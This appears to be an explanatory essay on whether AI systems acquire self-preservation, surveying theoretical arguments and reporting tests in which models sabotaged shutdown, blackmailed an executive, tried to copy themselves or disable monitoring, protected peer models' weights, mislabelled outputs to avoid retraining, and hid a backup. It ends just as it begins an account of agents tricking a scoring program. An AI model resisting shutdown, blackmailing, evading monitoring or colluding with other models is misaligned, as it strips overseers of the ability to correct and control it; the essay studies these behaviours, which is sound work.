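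Even in these models, more power isn't always better. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power of 3/4 and another to a state with power of 2/3. With rewards drawn at random, the action that leads to more power is the best choice only a third of the time. An action can increase what an agent could achieve on average across goals and still be the worse choice for most of them. It is therefore risky to infer that every attempt to gain resources or control is worthwhile because survival keeps options open, though the case for avoiding a permanent shutdown is stronger than the case for seeking power in general.

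Turner was working on an early version of the proof during the LeCun exchange, and he later criticised the debate as confused. He objected to the argument from evolution, but his broader complaint was that the participants never specified an environment and a range of possible objectives. If they had, they could have debated how likely it is that seeking power would be optimal, or that training would produce it. He agreed more often with Russell and Bengio, but he thought LeCun and Zador made some good points, and he read the orangutan example as evidence that some intelligent creatures don't prioritise power. Turner's theorem is about what is optimal, and it supports far fewer conclusions about what training produces, which matters more for machines people actually build.

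### Ideal agents and the value of staying alive

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau compared four types of idealised agent and worked out how each would behave if it could tamper with its own inputs and if the environment could destroy it. The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward signal, the goal-seeking agent tries to reach a target as quickly as possible, the prediction-seeking agent tries to predict what it will observe, and the knowledge-seeking agent looks for environments that it knows nothing about.

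Each agent has access to a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its own observations. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the reinforcement learner gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step if it uses the box and less than 1 on average if it doesn't, so it uses the box. After that, nothing it does in the outside world can raise its score, but someone could still lower the score by destroying the machine. Ring and Orseau concluded that under reasonable assumptions this agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

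This reverses the order LeCun expected. The agent abandons its task, but the survival motive remains because there is always more reward to collect. The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which doesn't reliably choose the box, presumably because it can't learn anything from observations it has written for itself.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments about the delusion box are written formally but aren't complete proofs. The result also depends on the agent valuing the signal itself. Omohundro had already noted that a chess robot told to maximize its win counter would just increase the counter, while one that valued actual wins would have no reason to. Nobody can yet be sure which of the two a given training method will produce.

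An ideal agent can also be indifferent to death, or even seek it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that whether such an agent avoids death depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative. In this model, death is equivalent to receiving zero reward from then on. An agent that earns between 0 and 1 at every step can do no worse than zero, so it will try to stay alive, while one that earns between −1 and 0 can do no better than zero, so it will try to die.

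An engineer could turn one of these agents into the other by subtracting 1 from every reward, even though this wouldn't change how the agent ranked any two lives of the same length. This is a serious problem for the view that a goal as such implies a reason to survive, because the reason also depends on how the goal scores the agent's absence. Subtracting 1 is less helpful as a safety measure. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* warns that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

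### Self-protection without the reasoning

In all these arguments an agent reasons that survival serves its goal. A system could also come to protect itself without such reasoning, for example if training turns a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses this process in detail. Developers often can't write down what they want, so they have a system learn a reward function from human choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Common methods can't distinguish these two cases, so the learned function may reward vegetables for their own sake.

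Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how badly this can go. An agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state where it loses 1 point, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the wait lasts 100 rounds on average. The best policy then earns 99 points every 102 rounds, or about 0.97 per round. But suppose the learned reward function gives the intermediate state 5 points because people value getting there. Under that function, going round the loop would earn about 1.03 points per round, while staying in the intermediate state would earn 5. The agent therefore stays there for good, and under the true reward function it loses 1 point every round, the worst possible result.

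Marklund and colleagues cite a similar real case from a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but the learned reward function assigned value to reaching the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Self-preservation could become an end in itself in the same way. People who train a household robot might prefer to see it charged and undamaged because it can then do more work, and the learned reward function might come to reward the charge itself. Marklund and colleagues give an example in which people want the system to shut down and the learned reward function gives it points for steps toward shutdown. The system could then earn the most by taking those steps forever without shutting down. They prove this severe failure only for their three-state example and leave a general theorem to later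 work, so it isn't known how often it would happen in practice.

If it did happen, the system would have a self-protective drive in the full sense. It would still try to survive after delivering the coffee, or when a reliable replacement could take over the job. Evolution seems to have done much the same with animals. Marklund and colleagues note that the desires for food and play appear to be hardwired, although they serve genetic fitness only indirectly. Training might likewise give machines instincts that nobody intended.

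An AI might also protect itself by imitating people. Bostrom points out that a digital mind made by copying a human brain might inherit the motives of the person it came from. Language models copy people less directly. They learn from writing in which people and fictional computers facing death usually plead, hide or fight back, and an agent built on such a model might do the same. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that in a survival simulation, OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked another agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. This difference is consistent with imitation but doesn't show that imitation was the cause. Self-protection of this kind would probably be erratic, and it could appear even in a system with no stake in the outcome.

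The remaining way an AI could acquire a self-protective drive is selection among copies. *Survival Strategies* (2008) traces our own survival instincts to this process. Selection can occur outside biology, but it requires that copies differ, that the differences pass to the next copies, and that they affect which copies last.

Suppose that 1% of the copies of a model have an accidental change that makes them harder to find and delete. Every month people delete half of the ordinary copies and a quarter of the changed ones, and users then restore the total by copying whatever is left. The ratio of changed to ordinary copies grows by half each month, so the changed ones become the majority within a year. This happens even if none of the copies has a goal or any idea that someone might delete it.

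Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication is a good reason to think that this kind of selection isn't happening on any scale yet, and exact copies of the weights have no differences to select between. If AI systems did escape human control, every incomplete attempt to remove them would leave behind the copies that were hardest to remove.

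## The view that it depends on the goals and the design

On the third view, whether a machine will protect itself depends on its goals and design, and no general rule about intelligence or goals can settle the question in advance. A chess engine and a coffee robot both have goals, for example, but only the robot has a reason to interfere with its off switch. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that staying in operation could become useful to a system, depending on the system and the constraints around it.

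### Survival as one goal among several

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the argument from instrumental convergence (AIC) into three steps:

- AIC-1: Across a wide range of final goals and situations, preserving itself would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal.
- AIC-2: Therefore agents with those goals, in those situations, will probably pursue self-preservation.
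- AIC-3: Therefore they will probably avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects to the move from AIC-1 to AIC-2. AIC-1 is about single goals, but an agent may have many final goals, and what helps with one can hinder another. Suppose a robot values delivering a coffee at 1 point and obeying its owner at 2. If the owner asks it to switch off on the way to the kitchen, it scores 2 by complying and at most 1 by carrying on. Survival would help it deliver the coffee but would not serve its goals taken together. The argument therefore requires a stronger premise, AIC-1′, that survival serves a wide range of whole sets of goals. It also requires an account of how agents weigh the goals in a set against each other.

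Thorstad also finds the conclusion too weak to support fears of catastrophe. Those fears require AIC-3′, the claim that agents would avoid shutdown even when their actions would lead to human extinction or something comparably permanent. Such a catastrophe would set back many final goals, so an agent with any of them would have a reason to stop before causing one. This objection matters less for whether an AI is easy to destroy, because a machine that resisted only when little was at stake would still be hard to stop.

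The best reply to the first objection is that an agent with many goals still needs to exist to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses utility functions, which score every possible outcome and so already include all of an agent's goals and their relative weights. A surviving agent can do nothing, just as a destroyed one would, but it can usually do much more, so survival never reduces the range of results an agent can bring about. Tarsney proves that if we know nothing about an agent's utility function, we should think it more likely than not to choose the larger range.

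This reply works well for accidents, such as a power surge that would destroy the robot, but less well for requests to switch off. Tarsney notes that treating a surviving agent that does nothing as equivalent to a dead one takes some idealisation. The two are not equivalent for a robot that values doing as its owner asks, because refusing to switch off is disobedience even if the robot then stands idle. Such a robot could reasonably fit itself with a surge protector and still let its owner unplug it.

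A request can also change what an agent believes. Suppose a robot estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its plan to fetch one coffee will cause a disaster as bad as losing 1,000 coffees. Carrying on is worth about 0.9 coffees. Then its owner asks it to stop. If owners always ask when a disaster is coming, and otherwise ask only one time in 100, the request raises the chance of disaster to about 1 in 100 and lowers the value of carrying on to about −9 coffees. The robot would switch itself off even without a rule requiring it to obey. But this works only if the robot gives the disaster about as much weight as people do. A robot that valued only coffees would learn from the request only that someone might be about to unplug it.

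Thorstad compares the agent he has in mind to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. He concludes that anyone who expects catastrophic resistance must defend the further assumption that agents will be badly confused about what people want or largely unconcerned with it. That seems right, but the claim that an AI without a survival drive would be easy to stop also needs a further assumption. Such an AI may still have other goals that give it reasons to stay on. To be easy to stop, it must also have a goal that outweighs those reasons, such as respect for its owner's wishes, and leaving out the survival drive doesn't give it one.

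### What agents with random goals would do

Even if survival would serve all of an agent's goals, it might not be worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. People often say that an AI "will be incentivised" to survive. They may mean that survival would be useful to it or that it would be rational for it to pursue survival, and only the second is a basis for predicting its behaviour.

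Gallow tests whether pursuing survival would be rational by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are unknown. He assigns a random score to each way the world could turn out, without favouring any outcome, and has Sia choose the act with the highest expected score. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would keep it alive and the other would end it.

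A series of choices can give a different result. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when Sia takes one. On the first day, Sia should take the prize only if it wants that prize more than any of the four still to come. If every prize is equally likely to be its favourite, the chance of that is one in five, so Sia will probably wait. Turner and colleagues' proof about shutdown has the same basis. Gallow accepts that random desires favour acts that allow more choices later.

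Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin by playing, so a Sia that picks a whole plan and sticks to it will probably play. The example shows that keeping choices open and staying alive can require different actions, but it depends on a game in which the safe option ends all further choice. Usually, permanent shutdown ends further choice and staying on preserves it, so Gallow's own result gives an agent some bias towards staying on when it gives up nothing by doing so.

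That bias may still be small. Gallow notes that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but that doesn't make them likely to pick 500,000,000. Similarly, an agent could be more likely to resist shutdown than to take another particular action without being likely to resist.

Gallow finds better support for Bostrom's claim that agents try to keep their goals. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, or change them in a way that guarantees the first outcome. Keeping them lets Sia choose whichever outcome it now prefers, so randomly chosen desires are more likely to favour keeping them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes this kind of argument. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal has not failed to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that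 goal. But an agent deciding whether to let someone change its goal still has the old one, and can foresee that the change would make that goal harder to achieve.

Tarsney's work shows another limit on prediction. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to a half and leave the others at one in six each. An agent that would hate one outcome and be content with any other should rule out the bad one, because it is then certain to be content rather than having a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome should raise its probability, because a half is better than a third. Which option gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants. An AI might face a similar trade-off between hiding on a small machine and staying in an exposed data centre where it could accomplish more.

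The trade-offs matter less to an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would have reason to seek that much power, unless it expected to do well without it or would have to give up a lot in the attempt. The convergence thesis predicts much less when many comparable agents compete. It is therefore better supported for a superintelligence that could overpower everyone than for the AI agents people use today.

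But real training doesn't pick goals at random. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for this by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the situations it covered. They then constructed new situations in which most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that, on their assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be at least as likely to steal an unattended albino snake as to walk away, but current models generalise better than that.

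Thorstad is right that the assumption is implausible, but an agent that generalises better could learn from training either to respect requests or to finish every task despite obstacles. Thorstad agrees that it might be useful to include more experience with shutdown requests in training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise extends Gallow's argument by pointing out that we can infer little about a particular agent from what most goals favour without assumptions about how it learns and where it was trained.

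### Systems with little reason to protect themselves

The simplest way to avoid a self-protective motive is to build something that isn't an agent. Gallow asks why a superintelligence couldn't direct air traffic or manage someone's finances without wanting anything. A system that only predicted protein structures might far exceed human ability in its field without ever comparing a future in which it was running with one in which it wasn't. It could still be very hard to destroy if enough people kept copies.

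The difficulty is that people want agents. Tarsney expects developers to build them because they could replace a lot of human labour, and if a company sold only non-agents, its customers might turn them into agents themselves.

Agents whose tasks soon end have little to gain from staying switched on, as the coffee calculation showed. Thornley reached a similar result in a more general setting. According to the abstract of an earlier version of *The Shutdown Problem*, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate its shutdown button. A developer could therefore break a year-long project into thousands of short jobs and give each to an agent that cared only about its own job. But a person or an AI still has to plan the project and pass work from one job to the next. If an AI does the planning, it has the long-term goal and therefore the motive to survive.

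An agent also has little reason to resist if a successor, like the second coffee robot, would do its work equally well. This is easiest to arrange for routine jobs, where a company can run many copies of one model and replace any that fail. But an agent that cares how long a job takes might still object to a reliable successor that needed a week to catch up.

### Changing what being off is worth

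These agents still prefer staying on whenever it would help them. A designer could instead change how the agent values being off. The theorems in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* show how much this value matters, since subtracting 1 from every reward can make an idealised agent seek death instead of avoiding it. In most models of learning from reward, the same subtraction would not change the best course of action.

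Suppose an agent expects an average reward of 0.6 on each of its next ten steps. Staying alive is worth 6 points and death is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. If the designer subtracts 1 from each reward while the agent is alive, staying alive is worth −4, and the agent seeks death. The agent is equally intelligent in both cases, and neither version needs an explicit concept of death, because death is worth 0 simply because rewards stop.

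The theorems cover an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and faces a choice that would certainly kill it at once. An idealised agent that has to learn about its environment observes only what it survives, so it becomes ever more confident that it will survive on its present course, whatever the true danger. It may still expect to die if it does something different. Its overconfidence could lead it to neglect protecting itself, even if it had every reason to want to live. No computer can carry out the calculations these idealised agents require, so nobody could build one, but they show that self-protection depends on beliefs about danger as well as on goals.

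A designer could also change the value of being off directly:

| Value of being off | What an agent does if carrying on is worth 6 points |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tries to stay on |
| 6 | Has no reason to prefer either |
| 10 | Tries to get itself switched off |

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an agent of the kind in the bottom row, whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that developers might be able to build it with reinforcement learning, and that it would avoid some dangerous instrumental goals. If the agent acquired a dangerous ability, such as breaking out of its restrictions, it would probably use that ability to switch itself off, which would alert its developers.

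To get useful work from an agent that wants to be shut down, its owner would have to withhold shutdown until it finished a task. The agent might then look for a quicker way to get switched off, such as frightening people. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this worry about manipulation and argue that they can overcome it. Much would also depend on the exact goal. An agent that wanted to be shut down once might be harmless afterward, but one that wanted to stay off forever would have a reason to destroy its backups and perhaps to stop anyone from rebuilding it.

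The middle row avoids both problems, but the balance is hard to maintain. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even at some cost to themselves. An agent that expects better results with the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that expects worse results will try to cause it. If the agent is exactly indifferent between the two, a slight improvement in either is enough to make it prefer that one.

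Thornley's proposed solution uses incomplete preferences. Someone who can't decide between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician usually lacks a preference rather than being indifferent. If they were indifferent, an extra £10 a year for musicians would settle the matter. Thornley wants an agent to lack preferences between lives of different lengths in the same way. It would rank two possible lives only if they were the same length, so it would prefer a two-hour life with more coins to a two-hour life with fewer, but would have no preference between a two-hour life and a five-hour one. Time spent guarding the off switch would then be wasted, because it would leave the agent with fewer coins for whatever length of life it had.

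Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents on this principle to collect coins in simple grids. The training rewarded agents for doing well at each length of life but not for favouring one length over another. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between the available lengths while collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

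The main difficulty is reduced performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short life, or postpone its shutdown and collect two in a long one. An ordinary agent would choose the long life and collect two, while an agent that chose evenly between the lives would average 1.5. If the long life offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the other would average 50.5. Thorstad argues that this loss can be arbitrarily large, and that a longer life should often be better because the agent can do more good in it. The example also raises a safety problem, because an agent that chose evenly would still postpone shutdown about half the time when doing so required no sacrifice.

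Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, tries to remove the value that a system places on its own continuation, rather than train a self-preserving system to defer to people. Take two states of the world, *s* and *s′*, that are identical except that the agent is running in one and not in the other. The agent is existentially indifferent if

U(*s*) − U(*s′*) = G(*s*) − G(*s′*),

where U measures how much the agent values a state and G measures how well its final goal is going there. In other words, the agent gives itself no extra points for being alive.

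Russell's coffee robot meets this definition because it values only coffee, yet it still resists shutdown. Mao accepts that an existentially indifferent system could correctly judge that it would serve its goal better than any available replacement, and act on that judgment. A system can therefore lack a self-protective drive, as the definition requires, and still protect itself. To prevent this, Mao adds a constraint that stops the system from treating its own existence as a variable when it reasons about how to achieve its goal. Preventing self-protective behaviour depends almost entirely on that constraint, but an agent that couldn't reason about being off might also struggle to plan for maintenance or hand over unfinished work.

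A system could also learn to express indifference while still preferring to continue. Mao calls this "suppressed teleological frustration" and thinks it would become more dangerous as systems became more capable. The experiments so far can't rule this out. Training a model on 500 synthetic examples changed its wording on all five of Mao's measures, but Mao did not test whether it behaved differently when someone threatened to shut it down.

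### Orders to stop and acts of sabotage

An agent that didn't care how long it ran would let its owner switch it off, but it would also let a vandal smash it. Most owners would want to prevent the vandalism and still be able to switch the agent off. A bank wants its cash machine to withstand a crowbar and still open for a technician, and the developer of an expensive model has similar reasons to protect it from intruders.

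Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots a version of this arrangement. In *Runaround* (1942), the First Law forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, and the Second requires it to obey human orders that don't conflict with the First. The Third Law requires a robot to protect its own existence as long as this doesn't conflict with the other two. An owner would want this law for commercial reasons, since a robot without it might walk off a cliff during an errand. Because the Third Law ranks below the Second, the owner can still order the robot to stop.

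But Asimov's own stories show how the arrangement goes wrong. The makers of an expensive robot called Speedy have strengthened its Third Law. When someone casually sends it to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool on Mercury, the weak order and the strong instinct for self-preservation cancel out, and Speedy runs in circles around the pool. In *The Bicentennial Man* (1976), two strangers consider taking a robot called Andrew apart. The Third Law makes a robot avoid hazards such as cliffs, but it wouldn't protect Andrew if the strangers firmly ordered him not to resist, because the Second Law takes priority and covers orders from any human being.

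A robot could be designed to obey only authorised people, but it would have to work out who they are. Suppose that one in 1,000 shutdown orders is a forgery, and that the robot's checks catch 99% of forgeries but also reject 1% of genuine orders. Out of 100,000 orders, it would reject 99 forgeries and 999 genuine orders. If it resisted every order it rejected, it would be resisting its rightful owner in about ten cases out of eleven. A robot that preferred to stay on would also have a motive to find orders suspicious, so its mistakes might not be random.

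Defences against sabotage often work just as well against an owner. A hidden backup protects a model from deletion by its developer as well as by an intruder. A developer could avoid this by keeping a complete list of the backups and the only means of unlocking them, but a thief could steal both. If a developer lost control of a dangerous system or refused to stop it, police or soldiers might try to destroy it, and the system might never have learned to obey them. An AI that accepted its owner's orders and fought off everyone else could therefore be very hard to destroy in an emergency, even if its owner could easily shut it down on an ordinary day.

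People can avoid much of this difficulty by protecting the machine themselves. With guards, locks and backups under human control, the AI doesn't have to decide who is a saboteur and can remain passive whoever comes to switch it off. Its owner loses any extra protection the AI could have provided, but doesn't have to rely on the AI's judgement about when to fight back.

Two leading developers lean towards this solution in their written rules. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, forbid them to pursue self-preservation, evade shutdown or accumulate resources as ends in themselves. They also call for a time limit on any agreed period of autonomous work, after which the model stops unless someone renews it. The ban on treating survival as an end in itself targets a self-protective drive, while the time limit does more to address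 the instrumental motive, because it makes stopping part of the task.

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct it, retrain it or shut it down, and not to copy itself out of its developer's control, though it may openly object. If someone has stolen the weights, Claude should stop helping, but it should still not deceive people, escape or resist shutdown. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to justify those behaviours by its own judgement about who is in charge. Unlike Asimov's robots, which must protect themselves unless an order prevents it, Claude is supposed to leave its protection to people, even when its weights have been stolen.

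Anthropic has also committed to keeping the weights of the models it has deployed for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. A model that cares about its weights and believes this promise could have one less reason to resist being switched off, since retirement would not erase them. The commitment also keeps retired models in storage, where someone could restart them.

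## What tests of current AI systems show about self-protection

OpenAI and Anthropic have written down how they want their models to respond to shutdown, but only tests can show how the models actually respond. As far as anyone knows, nobody built a survival drive into the models researchers have tested, so if one protects itself, the behaviour must have another source.

### A shutdown in the middle of a task

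In May 2025, Palisade Research, an independent research group, gave AI models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer they could operate. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A compliant model would ask anyway and be shut down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer more problems.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, a research review by Chin (2026), reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to comply, and in 7 of 100 when it had been told to allow the shutdown. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models almost always complied.

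In October 2025, Palisade extended the test to thirteen models and tried clearer instructions. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message included a request to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when also told to accept shutdown even if its task was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over literally any other instruction.

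Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under similarly strict wording. The difference may be due to Palisade testing its instructions both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model. If so, the effect of a shutdown instruction can depend heavily on where it appears, which would make it a poor safeguard in an emergency.

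Thorstad thinks the study provides little evidence about catastrophes. It covered a single task in which nobody could be hurt, and Grok 4 was the only model that kept resisting at a high rate after being asked to comply. He suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models are evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for models that have received the request, but without it, the most capable models resisted nearly every time. A person who has to stop a machine in a hurry may not have written such a request beforehand.

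The test also measured the model's willingness to resist shutdown rather than its ability to do so. The shutdown mechanism was on a computer the model could operate, but a company could cut the power to its own servers without the model's cooperation.

### Unclear instructions

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a simpler explanation than self-protection for why models had resisted shutdown in an earlier test. The team argued that the user had asked the models to solve a set of problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without making clear which mattered more. The team built its own version of the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. When Gemini did not comply with a request to allow shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. It also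 often wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

The team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, which is stricter than Palisade's standard. Each version of the test had 1,000 runs:

| What the user told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
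| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |

The last two versions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, and Thorstad cites them as a reason not to read too much into Palisade's findings. Zero cases in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, about 30 instances could resist if someone shut down 10,000 at once.

The team then delayed the shutdown until the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. This is better evidence against a survival drive than the results from the clearer wording, because a model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after the task as before it.

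Palisade's researchers replied that they had never blamed an overall wish to survive, and agreed that the resistance came largely from a drive to complete the task. The ARY News headline *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive* goes further than Palisade did. Palisade had listed survival behaviour as one possible explanation, along with ambiguous instructions and the final stages of training. Its researchers also pointed out that their own strict wording had not stopped every model from resisting. They doubted that finding wording that works would prove much, because with enough searching someone can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour without learning why it occurred or when it will return.

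Both teams therefore think the models resisted mainly because they had work to finish. The coffee robot resists for the same reason, so the results support the convergence thesis even though they count against a survival drive. They also support Thorstad's point that other goals can outweigh survival, since most of the models put a clear instruction ahead of the maths.

How reassuring this is depends on where a model gets its goals. If it takes them from the instructions it has just received, an operator can tell it in plain English to put shutdown first. If training gives it a lasting goal of its own, that instruction might not work. According to Chin, Palisade's researchers suspect that training already contributes, because rewarding models for correct answers in maths and coding may also teach them to get around obstacles.

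### Threats of replacement

In a study published in June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that day and that he was having an affair. Nolan reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025) that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

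R1 is an open-weight model, so nobody can recall its copies. Its weights have no motives while they sit on a disk, but this result suggests that running R1 as an agent with a task can give it a reason to protect itself. An open-weight model can then have both a motive to protect itself and copies in many places, which is the combination that worries people most.

The setting was highly artificial. The researchers said they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options, such as raising an objection. In an even more extreme scenario, most of the models took an action that led to the executive's death, but Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived" and had not seen this behaviour in real use. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

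The technology news site The Decoder reports that many models resorted to blackmail even when the company was replacing them only for performance reasons and the replacement didn't threaten their assigned goal. This looks more like a wish to survive, but one of the models' common justifications was distrust of the new model. An agent that cared only about the work could also distrust its replacement, as Omohundro expected when he wrote that each copy of a system would trust its own commitment most.

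Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that such results came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. Without that language, the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing, as Kahn reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The researchers added that businesses hardly ever use such language in their prompts. Apollo Research had seen a similar pattern in December 2024 with OpenAI's o1. When o1 had a strongly worded goal and found signs that it would soon be replaced, it tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable its monitoring in less than 1% of tests.

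Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more direct check, in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was in a test. Its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. A perfect score can therefore make a model look safer than it is, although 7% is still far below the rates found in 2025.

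In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training a Claude model on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs had cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Chin notes that newer Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. But the test has been public since 2025, so a model could learn to avoid this kind of blackmail without changing how it responds to other threats.

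### Models that protect other models

In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz studied whether one model would protect another. They asked a model to grade a second model's work, or to manage the files containing the second model's weights, in a fictional company where doing the job properly would get the second model shut down. The prompts neither told the first model to prevent the shutdown nor stressed the importance of any goal.

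The tests covered GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, and all seven models protected their peers at significant rates. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a peer it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to help shut down a peer, called the shutdown unethical and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it. The models protected uncooperative peers too, though less strongly.

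An AI that is indifferent to its own fate could still be hard to destroy because other AIs guard it. The claim that such an AI is easy to destroy depends on it being on its own, but companies increasingly run several agents together and have some supervise others.

Some models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its shutdown would leave the peer without a partner. The 1% rate suggests that Gemini 3 Pro had little drive to keep running for its own sake in that setting.

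Pursuit of the task doesn't explain these results well, because the models undermined the grading or file management they were assigned. Confusion doesn't explain them well either, because some models graded honestly when they thought people were watching and cheated when they thought nobody was, so they seem to have known what their overseers wanted. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause. Their possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training text, a genuine motive to preserve models, and safety training that gave the models too broad a concept of harm. Claude Haiku 4.5's complaint that a shutdown would be "harmful" fits the last explanation well.

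Lynch and colleagues found in July 2026 that models may also try to protect a way of behaving. They asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". But the researchers told the models this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When they reversed the consequence, so that an incorrect label would discourage refusals, its error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

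These results are consistent with Bostrom's prediction that an agent might care more about preserving its goals than about preserving any one copy of itself. In some transcripts, Opus 4.8 described the label as a threat to future versions of itself, but in others it objected only to teaching an AI to obey harmful orders. GPT-5.5 made the error 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%, but this comparison is unfair to Claude because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important.

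The same researchers describe a simulated Gemini 3.1 Pro agent whose instructions told it to comply gracefully with shutdown. When its operator began to wind down its work, the agent wrote, "First, I need to back myself up. I can't risk being deleted." It saved its memory files in a public place, and when the operator told it to remove them, it made a hidden copy. This is perhaps the clearest example so far of a model trying to preserve itself when no unfinished task required it to. But it is a single transcript from researchers who were looking for bad behaviour, and the agent saved its memory rather than its weights. The scenario was also based on a real agent that had publicly attacked a person who rejected its work, so it may have invited a dramatic response.

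### The Hugging Face breach

An AI can also do a lot of harm without any apparent interest in its own survival. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Design mistakes had made some of the exercises impossible, and agents given one of these began looking for a way to trick the program that scored them.

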